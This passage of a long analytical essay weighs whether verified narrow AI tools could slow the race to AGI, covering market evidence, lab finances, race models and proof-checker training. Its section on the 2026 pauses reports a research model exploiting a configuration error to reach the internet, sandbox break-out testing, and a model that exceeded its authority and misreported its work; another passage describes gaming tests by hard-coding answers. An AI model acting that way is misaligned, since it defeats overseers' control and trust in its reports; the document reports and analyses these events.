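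*FinBERT2* proposes using the small model for high-volume specialised work and a general one for everything else. The bank would then send less work to the general model but would still pay for it. None of these studies reports what banks spent on general AI before and after they adopted a specialised model.

### Weather and proteins

Specialised models are much further ahead in the physical sciences. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based weather forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It has about 37 million parameters and was trained on past weather, not text. Since 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one, which the AI model outperforms by up to 20% on some measures. A chatbot normally looks up a forecast instead of making one. Google's general assistant, Gemini, for example, gets forecasts from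 Google's specialised weather models.

General agents can also use AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes far better than a chatbot could and isn't built on a language model. In *The Virtual Lab* (2025), Kyle Swanson and colleagues had a team of GPT-4o agents plan the design of small antibody-like proteins that bind to the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents chose AlphaFold and two other specialised programs and wrote code to combine them. These programs made the general agents more useful for this project.

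AI weather models and AlphaFold show that narrow systems can be extremely valuable, and they are often cited as evidence that the world can do without general agents. But they are weak evidence that buyers choose narrow tools over general agents, because weather models compete with supercomputer simulations and AlphaFold competes with slow, expensive laboratory work. When these tools appeared, forecasters and biologists had no general agent that could do the same job, so there was none for the tools to replace.

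General models are also starting to write specialised ones. In 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google had a language model write and repeatedly improve scientific software. Fourteen of the resulting programs predicted Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A health service that adopted one of these programs would be using a narrow tool, but somebody would have paid for general AI to write it.

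### Power grids and supply chains

Specialised software is still clearly better at working out how much each generator on a power grid should produce. For example, Klamkin and colleagues' method can guarantee a schedule within 1% of the lowest possible cost. A language model by itself can't give such a guarantee. In *GridMind* (2025), Hongwei Jin and colleagues therefore use language models to interpret an engineer's question and explain the answer, and conventional solvers to do the calculations.

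Microsoft took the same approach to supply chains in 2023 with OptiGuide. A planner might ask how costs would change if a supplier raised its prices by 10%. The language model turns the question into code, and the company's existing planning software works out the answer. The planning software is still essential, but Microsoft has added a general model on top of it.

Narrow systems can also run parts of a supply chain by themselves. Meng Qi and colleagues ran a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer JD.com with a neural network that decides when and how much to reorder. The network cut inventory costs substantially compared with the company's existing method. The experiment did not include a general agent, so it does not show whether JD.com would otherwise have bought one.

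In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a general agent based on Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money, partly by selling goods below cost. It did much better after Anthropic gave it better software for tracking stock and customers. This narrow software seems to have made the agent more valuable, but Anthropic also switched to newer versions of Claude, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software.

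### How demand responds to prices

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how buyers respond to AI prices, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Expensive models are usually better, so to separate the effect of price from that of quality, they looked at open-source models that several companies host at different prices.

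Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −1.1. If a host cuts its price by 10%, its customers use about 12% more, and its revenue rises by about 1%. But some of that extra use comes from other hosts, so total demand must respond less. They conclude that in the short run, a price cut across the whole market would probably reduce total spending. Over several years it could have the opposite effect, as companies find new uses for cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand isn't very sensitive to price, though some very cheap models seem to have led people to use AI for many more tasks.

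The claim that buyers substitute narrow tools for general agents depends on how much sales of general agents change when a narrow tool gets cheaper. The estimate of −1.1 does not measure this, and it would be compatible with tools and agents being substitutes, complements or unrelated.

### How demand responds to new products

Product launches provide slightly closer evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its previous model on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of other companies' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both fast and cheap, became popular without visibly reducing use of rival models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarises this research, suggests that such models may have enlarged the market. It adds that customers may find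 it hard to move applications built around one model.

If a cheap general model can become popular without taking business from its rivals, a controller that does only one job may well do the same. But Demirer and colleagues looked at only about 20 days on either side of each launch, which is too short to detect slow switching. Grok was also free in at least one popular coding app, which may have attracted people who would never have paid for a rival. In a market growing this fast, a rival can also lose many future customers while its sales keep rising.

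A low price alone doesn't attract many customers. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, but by December 2025 they made up only a quarter of use on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the text on average, at six times the price. Buyers must value something that the ability tests don't measure, perhaps reliability or support. Sellers of verified tools might be able to offer those too, but they can't rely on a lower price alone to attract buyers.

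Other findings are more encouraging for narrow tools. Buyers often choose models well below the best available, and they use much less capable ones for translation than for programming. But most companies that used several models on Microsoft's service did more than 90% of their work with one of them. If companies dislike dividing their work among several general models, they may be even less willing to manage dozens of narrow tools.

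### An experiment that could measure substitution

Demirer and colleagues say the ideal way to study substitution would be to give a random group of users access to a model and withhold it from others. A seller of verified tools could do something similar by staggering its rollout. Suppose 800 retail chains want a verified ordering controller, but the seller can install only 400 this year and chooses those chains by lottery. During the year, average spending on general agents rises from £100,000 to £130,000 among chains with the controller, and from £100,000 to £150,000 among those still waiting. The controller has reduced agent spending by an average of £20,000 per chain, so it is a substitute.

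If growth in agent spending has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across chains, the trial would need about 390 chains in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. A pilot with five companies could show that a controller works, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether companies use it in place of general agents.

A third group should get the same controller without a proof. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether chains gave up their agents because the controller was verified or because it was good at ordering fans. Researchers should also record how much work the agents do, because agent prices can fall by a fifth in a month, and spending can then fall even if use rises. They should also count the seller's own spending on AI. If a customer spends £20,000 less on agents but the seller spends £10,000 per customer on general AI to build and update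 the controller, the net reduction is £10,000.

If the rollout continues in stages over several years, the usual statistical method can give the wrong answer because it partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, as Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021. If the early chains are still cutting back on agents when the later ones get the controller, the later chains will look as if they cut back less than they did, or even as if they bought more. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each new group only with chains that are still waiting for the controller.

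Even a well-run trial would miss some effects on the wider market. If many chains stopped buying agents, the companies selling them might cut their prices and win customers in other industries.

Researchers might also make a similar comparison without a lottery if regulators in different countries approved the same controller at different times, for reasons unrelated to demand for agents. A one-day outage of a controller would show whether customers turn to agents when they have no alternative, but not what they would choose to buy over a year.

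None of the studies above measures how a narrow tool affects purchases of general agents. Hardly any verified tools are on sale, so someone would have to release one before its effect could be studied. But a company that sells ordinary ordering software could already test whether its unverified product reduces customers' spending on agents. If it didn't, a verified version would reduce that spending only if buyers switched because of the proof itself.

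## Whether customers or the pursuit of AGI drive the race

Even if a trial showed that verified controllers reduce spending on general agents, the race would slow only if AI developers needed that money or wanted it enough to change their plans. That depends on why they are racing. They may want sales now, money from investors who expect much larger sales later, AGI for its own sake, or the power it could give them. Governments may also push them because they fear that a rival state will build AGI first.

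Suppose verified tools take a fifth of OpenAI's agent sales. If current sales drive the company, it should move staff and computers from agents to tools. If investors' expectations drive it, the effect depends on what investors conclude. They might decide that agents will never earn enough to pay for new data centres, or they might fund a better agent to win the customers back.

If OpenAI's leaders want AGI itself, lost sales would only leave the company short of money, and it would raise more or cut other projects before it cut research. If rivalry between states is the main cause of the race, sales hardly matter, because a government that feared losing to a rival could pay for the research.

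### What the laboratories earn, lose and raise

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid for nearly all of its operating costs, while OpenAI's customers paid for less than half.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth since previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |

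Anthropic's figures come from its stock market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Companies don't usually have such quarterly figures audited. OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come from press reports, which Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* summarises. The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently, so the gap in revenue is less certain than the gap in losses.

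Anthropic's net loss looks far worse than its operating loss because much of it was an accounting effect. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year on revenue of $33.24 billion. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, so did the amount it owed noteholders. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half to such non-cash changes.

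In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investors had therefore paid for surprisingly little of its growth so far, and losing many customers would hurt the company.

Present sales can't explain Anthropic's spending commitments, though. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is 55% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. The company can keep these promises only if sales grow a great deal or investors pay.

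OpenAI's commitments were larger still. In November 2025, Altman posted an unaudited figure of about $1.4 trillion over eight years on social media. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue would take 35 years to reach that total.

Investors do react to financial news. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered this to about $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by then the company had also gone from an operating profit back to a loss.

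OpenAI found it harder to raise money. It had raised $122 billion in March 2026 and wanted at least $30 billion more in the autumn. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says OpenAI cut that target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2 December 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended the round.

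Anthropic had no such trouble, raising $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November and another $26 billion privately. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst who said investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Although investors became more cautious about AI in general that autumn, they gave one of the leading developers more money than any company had ever raised in a listing.

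Google and Meta can pay for AI research with profits from advertising. Alphabet, Google's owner, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so losing every agent customer wouldn't force it to stop its research. But even these companies now want outside money. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

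### What the founders say they want

OpenAI's founders said from the start that they wanted AGI. In its 2018 Charter, the company promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. It later warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". In 2024 Altman told an audience at Stanford that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills, because it was making AGI.

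Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk.

Anthropic has written its aim into its legal structure. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which directors must balance against shareholders' profits. A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders who lost money on agents would therefore find it hard to make Anthropic do something else. This structure protects the founders' aims but doesn't determine how fast they will pursue them, because directors could also slow down for safety at the shareholders' expense.

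The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, thinks talk of AGI serves companies' commercial interests. If AGI always seems close, investors keep paying for computing, governments hesitate to regulate, and the few companies that already have the data and the computers stay ahead. The institute points to a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could make $100 billion in profits. It thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect, because they also make the product sound extremely powerful.

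Remarks about accepting losses are easy to make and can help to raise money, so OpenAI's actions when its aims got in the way of fundraising are more informative. OpenAI had originally capped investors' returns so that most of the wealth from AGI would go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 its largest new investor, SoftBank, could have halved a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured and dropped the cap.

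That episode shows that investors have power over OpenAI, but it fits both explanations. A company would have dropped the cap if it only wanted money, or if it wanted AGI badly enough to accept whatever terms investors set for funding it. If AI Now is right, lost sales should matter more than the founders' statements suggest, because companies benefit from telling the AGI story only while investors believe AGI will be profitable.

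### What the laboratories build first

Anthropic's choice to work on coding doesn't show whether it is pursuing customers or AGI. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that much of the company's revenue comes from customers who use its models to write software, which is consistent with Anthropic building what sells. But a company that wanted AI to take over its own research would also work on coding first.

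Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. This figure doesn't measure how much of the company's effort goes into automating research, since the code includes ordinary products and people may still have chosen the experiments. According to Mowshowitz, though, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI improves the next version of itself, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this.

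If so, a smaller market for agents wouldn't remove the incentive to automate research. A company that only supplied general models to the makers of verified tools would still want better models than its rivals had, and AI to build them.

Computing budgets are better evidence of what drives the race than products are. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Its revenue that year was reportedly $3.7 billion, less than it spent on research and training computing alone. That spending makes sense only if OpenAI expected much larger sales later or wanted the results for other reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

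Anthropic also accepts some danger in return for speed. It warned investors in its IPO filing that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models improve faster than it could make them safe. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting this risk. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to avoid lawsuits, but they don't usually describe one as a consequence of their main plan.

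### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. In August it disclosed a two-week halt. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributes this halt to security risks OpenAI had found in its next model, Astra. In September OpenAI stopped again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

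Before training resumed, OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at explaining to users what it had done. Canceling the release meant losing sales, at least for a while, but a company that cared only about customers might have done the same, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

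The delay lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Between the two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI also said pacing development would make sense. But the prospectus Anthropic filed six weeks later was more guarded. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would do the rest only if the whole industry joined in.

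On the day of the listing, Amodei went further. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise will be tested if Anthropic considers a model unsafe when a rival is about to release a better one. That week, Bloomberg still described the two companies as locked in "a heated battle" for business customers.

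These events are evidence against the most extreme view of the race, that no company would dare to pause even for a day. OpenAI gave up several weeks of training and a planned release while Anthropic was growing fast. But the events don't show that either company would pause for a year on its own. OpenAI stopped because its models had become hard to contain, not because customers were buying narrow tools instead.

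### A race in which AGI is the prize

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which customers barely matter, because whoever deploys AGI first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Two players decide when to deploy. V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it turns out safe. If it doesn't, each player suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. S is the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The leader's expected payoff is

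(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both expressions contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following if V is greater than

I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in this threshold, so a worse disaster does nothing to deter the players from deploying. It does affect whether deploying is worthwhile at all, which requires V to be greater than

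[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π].

Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. Suppose also that the follower gets 10% of its value and that a catastrophe would cost each player $1,000 billion. The players race if AGI is worth more than $250 billion, but they can expect to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than $1,333 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth $500 billion, the leader expects to lose $375 billion and the follower $475 billion. Each player would still rather lead than follow, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If the catastrophe cost twice as much, the players would still race at $250 billion, but AGI would have to be worth more than $2,444 billion for them to expect to gain from deploying it.

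Tan's model doesn't include narrow tools, but they are easy to add. If both players keep earning $50 billion from tools no matter who deploys AGI, the money appears in both payoffs and cancels, just as the catastrophe does. The income also cancels if AGI makes the tools worthless, because both players lose it. It matters if only the follower keeps it, perhaps because the leader abandons its tool business. If the follower earns the $50 billion whenever the AGI turns out safe, the racing threshold rises from $250 billion to about $313 billion, which is still too low to stop a race for a $500 billion prize.

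Tools could also make the prize smaller by taking markets from AGI. If tools reduced the prize from $500 billion to $400 billion, the players would still race. Tools would have to halve it to stop the race, and much of what Tan counts as the prize is military and political dominance, which selling tools such as grid controllers does not provide.

Income from tools matters in Dalrymple's game because both players can hold back together and earn it in the meantime. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that if one player waits, its rival will deploy.

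Tan's result also depends on the rival deploying an AGI as dangerous as the one the player could deploy now. This fits poorly with the model's assumption that more research time makes AGI safer. Suppose that if one player holds back, the other deploys a year later, when the chance of safety has risen to 60%. The player that waited now expects to lose $370 billion as the follower, slightly less than the $375 billion it would have expected to lose by going first. If the catastrophe costs $2,000 billion instead, the player expects to lose $770 billion by waiting and $875 billion by leading, so a worse disaster does make the players more cautious. A year of income from tools that AGI would have replaced would then be a further reason to wait. These results hold only if the rival uses the extra year to make its AGI safer instead of deploying at once.

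Safety can also be a reason to race. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 55% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50% chance, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, then going first is worth an extra $50 billion to it. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's standards. Customers switching to tools would not give a company that thinks this way a reason to slow down.

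Tan's remedies don't involve customers either. One is to make developers deposit a large sum that they lose if they deploy an AGI without a safety certificate, and another is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the prize for the players to wait as long as would be best for both. Tan also predicts that limited disasters won't stop the race, because the prize remains. OpenAI's quick return to training fits that prediction fairly well, although the security failures did make OpenAI pause training for a while.

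### Whether rival states want AGI or its uses

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. It describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races alone gets a payoff of 4, two countries that hold back get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and a country that holds back alone gets 0.

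Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers leave out most of the dangers. A country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of its AI or let a small group seize it. Its rivals might also start a war to prevent it from dominating them. If such risks reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too, and the game would become a stag hunt. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence its rival's behavior.

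This is a good argument about what governments should do, but governments may not see the risks the same way. It also treats a country as one decision-maker. A company's owners could gain hundreds of billions of dollars from winning while the rest of the country bore most of the danger, so racing might be in their interest even if it wasn't in the country's.

American officials have talked about a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". AI companies use the same language when it helps them. OpenAI, for example, argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. The AI Now Institute describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler".

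But the 2025 plan is mostly about data centres, exports and getting people to use AI. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, said that year that he measured success by the market share of American AI. Verified tools that sold well abroad would help a country win a race for market share, which is quite different from a race for decisive military advantage.

The Chinese government also seems to care most about applications. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards practical use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, sets adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers factories, farms, hospitals and government offices, where many systems could be narrow, but it includes agents, so it isn't a plan for narrow tools alone.

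There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The Politburo told officials in 2023 to take the development of general AI seriously. The founder of the AI company DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba have each said that AGI is their company's goal. Nairametrics reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, about a ninth of what Anthropic raised in November. The difference may not reflect a lack of ambition, since American export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying many of the best chips.

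The evidence is consistent with a Chinese government that mainly wants to spread AI throughout its economy, while some Chinese companies also want AGI. If American officials believed this, they would have less reason to hurry. But American policy depends on what they believe about China, and they couldn't tell what DeepSeek was training from Chinese purchases of grid controllers.

### How far lost sales could slow the race

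In the example at the start, verified tools reduced spending on general agents by 6%. If Anthropic had lost 6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion, its operating loss would have grown from $0.57 billion to at most $1.6 billion. The same percentage loss would have increased OpenAI's operating loss from $10.9 billion to at most $11.5 billion. At the rate Anthropic was growing, it would have replaced the lost revenue in about two weeks. The loss would hurt more in a flat market, such as the one OpenAI seems to have faced in October and November, but it would still be small compared with what either company spends.

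Lost sales could do more damage by changing what investors expect. If a 6% fall in expected sales also cut Anthropic's share price by 6%, its listing would have raised about $5 billion less, which is small compared with the swings in its valuation in the weeks before. But tools might also make investors expect slower growth. Revenue that grows by 40% a year instead of 50% is 29% lower after five years, which would make contracts worth $895 billion much harder to pay for.

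OpenAI is the most exposed. If investors refused to cover its losses, it would have to cut its spending by about half or find the money elsewhere, and it would be hard to protect research from the cuts. That would slow OpenAI but might not slow the race, because money that leaves one developer may go to another. In November 2026, investors hesitated over OpenAI while they competed to buy shares in Anthropic. Developers can also sell verified tools themselves, or sell general models to the companies that make those tools, and spend the income on AGI.

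For a company whose leaders want AGI above all, lost sales matter only when the money runs out. Anthropic's cash and share-sale proceeds came to roughly $236 billion, but its computing contracts will use much of that if sales don't grow. A company in this position might even hurry and cut its safety work to reach AGI before it had to stop.

Lost sales would affect the race least where states drive it. Six per cent of Anthropic's revenue is about $4 billion a year, less than half of 1% of American defence spending. A government that thought its survival depended on AGI could easily replace that revenue.

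Lost sales would therefore most likely slow the race by discouraging investors, since the leading developers have promised to buy far more computing than their present customers can pay for. Tools would have to take enough business to make investors doubt the whole market for general agents, not just one company's share of it.

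## Whether work on machine-checked proof speeds up general AI

Verified tools could take sales from general agents and still speed up the race to general AI, if the research behind the tools makes general models more capable. Verified tools need AI that can write proofs, and developers can use the programs that check those proofs to train any language model.

### How a proof checker trains a model

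Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt, and long proofs take experts hours to grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on this problem in June 2025: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A proof checker removes the need for human grading when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, whose small trusted kernel accepts or rejects each proof automatically.

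Suppose the problem is to show that the sum of two odd numbers is even. One round of training might go like this:

1. A language model translates the problem into Lean: for all integers a and b, if a and b are odd, then a + b is even.
2. The model in training writes eight attempted proofs.
3. The kernel checks them and accepts two.
4. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0.
5. The training software subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each score. It then makes the two successful attempts (+0.75) more likely and the six failures (−0.25) less likely.

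If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will solve it at least once in only 0.8% of rounds of eight attempts. Developers therefore need many problems of medium difficulty, and harder ones as the model improves.

The kernel's proof check is also hard to cheat. If a model is rewarded for writing a program that sorts three test lists correctly, it could write one that recognises those three and prints the right answers. But it couldn't prove that this program sorts every list. A weak specification makes cheating possible again. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it.

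### AlphaProof and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first well-known success of this method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as two networks, one that translates problems into Lean and another that tries to prove them. The second network takes the facts proved so far and the remaining goal as input, then chooses the next step. It learns by the same method as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

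To train AlphaProof, DeepMind turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. A bad translation did little harm, because the network could practise on any statement that Lean could read, and could earn a reward by disproving a false one. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as special cases, and trained on those alone. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this step a breakthrough. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days.

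The provers of 2025 relied more on general language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between ordinary reasoning and pieces of Lean code. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a general model, DeepSeek-V3, first split each theorem into smaller goals for a specialised prover. In April 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had solved 49 of the 658 problems (about 7%) in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition. That December, ByteDance reported 88% on PutnamBench for Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained by reinforcement learning to call Lean while it worked. This is a large improvement in eight months, even though the two systems used very different amounts of computation.

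By 2026 a general model could do difficult formal work. OpenAI used its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to translate a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, into Lean and check it in 17 hours.

### Whether the skill carries over

The 2025 provers started from general language models, so they show that general ability helps with formal proof. There is much less evidence for the worry about spillover, which is that training on formal proof also improves general ability.

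Some small experiments did find a benefit. In 2025 Jialun Cao and colleagues trained open models on examples in five formal languages and found that they also improved at ordinary mathematics, reasoning and coding. However, the models learned by imitating examples rather than by having a checker reward their own attempts. Joshua Ong Jun Leang and colleagues used Lean to check the reasoning in automatically generated solutions to ordinary maths problems. After training on about 3,500 examples, three small models each gained 3.5 to 6 percentage points on a maths test.

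Ryo Kamoi and colleagues used formal tools to label the wrong steps in logic problems and proofs, then trained language models to find such steps. The models also became better at finding mistakes in ordinary written reasoning. If this holds for larger models, it could matter more than better proof-writing, because developers could use them as graders to train AI on work that no formal checker covers.

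Other results are less encouraging for spillover. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models that had extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well at maths gained little elsewhere. In a controlled test on one base model, reinforcement learning on maths improved performance in other subjects, while training by imitation often worsened it. The study used informal maths, but proof checkers are mostly useful for reinforcement learning, so the controlled test gives some reason to expect transfer from formal proof too. That would still need to be tested.

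None of these experiments measured agentic work, such as running a software project or negotiating with a supplier. OpenAI's result at the 2025 Olympiad comes closer, but the model didn't use Lean to solve the problems. The Decoder reports that this experimental general model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, without tools, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. According to an OpenAI researcher, the same reinforcement learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. So training for hard reasoning and training for agents can use much of the same system, with or without a proof checker.

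Google's choices also suggest that formal proof isn't essential. A year after AlphaProof's success, Google entered a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language and solved five problems within the competition's time limit. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that the model's training included "theorem-proving data", which may or may not mean formal proofs. In November 2025 DeepSeek reached the same standard with DeepSeekMath-V2. It used a language model to grade proofs in ordinary language and ran further checks on the grader's criticisms. Such a grader can make mistakes that Lean's kernel can't, but it doesn't need proofs to be translated into a formal language and could work for arguments outside mathematics.

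### What OpenAI's mathematics owed to Lean

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was also publishing Lean versions of proofs. If the model had found its results by proposing formal proofs until Lean accepted one, the release would be strong evidence that proof checkers can advance general AI.

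In the best-documented cases, AI found the mathematical arguments first and the machine-checked proofs came later. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution after about 88 hours, and 17 hours of work in Lean followed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, describes the same sequence for ten earlier results. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the model to write them up, and the model then formalised them.

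Most of the October results had no machine-checked proof when they came out. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts machine-checked proofs for 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42% of the main results. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof that had passed Lean's kernel could not have contained such an error, though the formal statement might still have differed from the one in the paper.

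Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model. Even if the claim is true, the agent could have run Lean while it worked.

So Lean mostly checked these results after the model had found them. But formal proofs may have helped train the model, and OpenAI has disclosed too little about the training to rule that out. The release could also contribute to the next round of training, since each theorem with a Lean proof gives other models a new and very difficult example to learn from.

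### ARIA's offer to the laboratories

ARIA wants AI companies to use its open-source proof tools for training. In the November 2025 interview with ARIA about the programme's change of course, Dalrymple said that frontier companies were eager for new and challenging tasks. He said tools and worked examples, such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol, could be "invaluable" to them. He called this a "win-win" because models that were better at proving things would make the tools more useful.

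Someone worried about the race could answer that general agents would benefit more than the safe tools. A public programme meant to reduce the risks of powerful AI would give training material to the companies racing to build it. Those companies could apply any improvement in reasoning to general agents immediately, while the grid controllers and firewalls would still need specifications, world models and buyers. Some people at the companies also connect proof with AGI. Scientific American interviewed two members of OpenAI's Olympiad team about how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to AGI.

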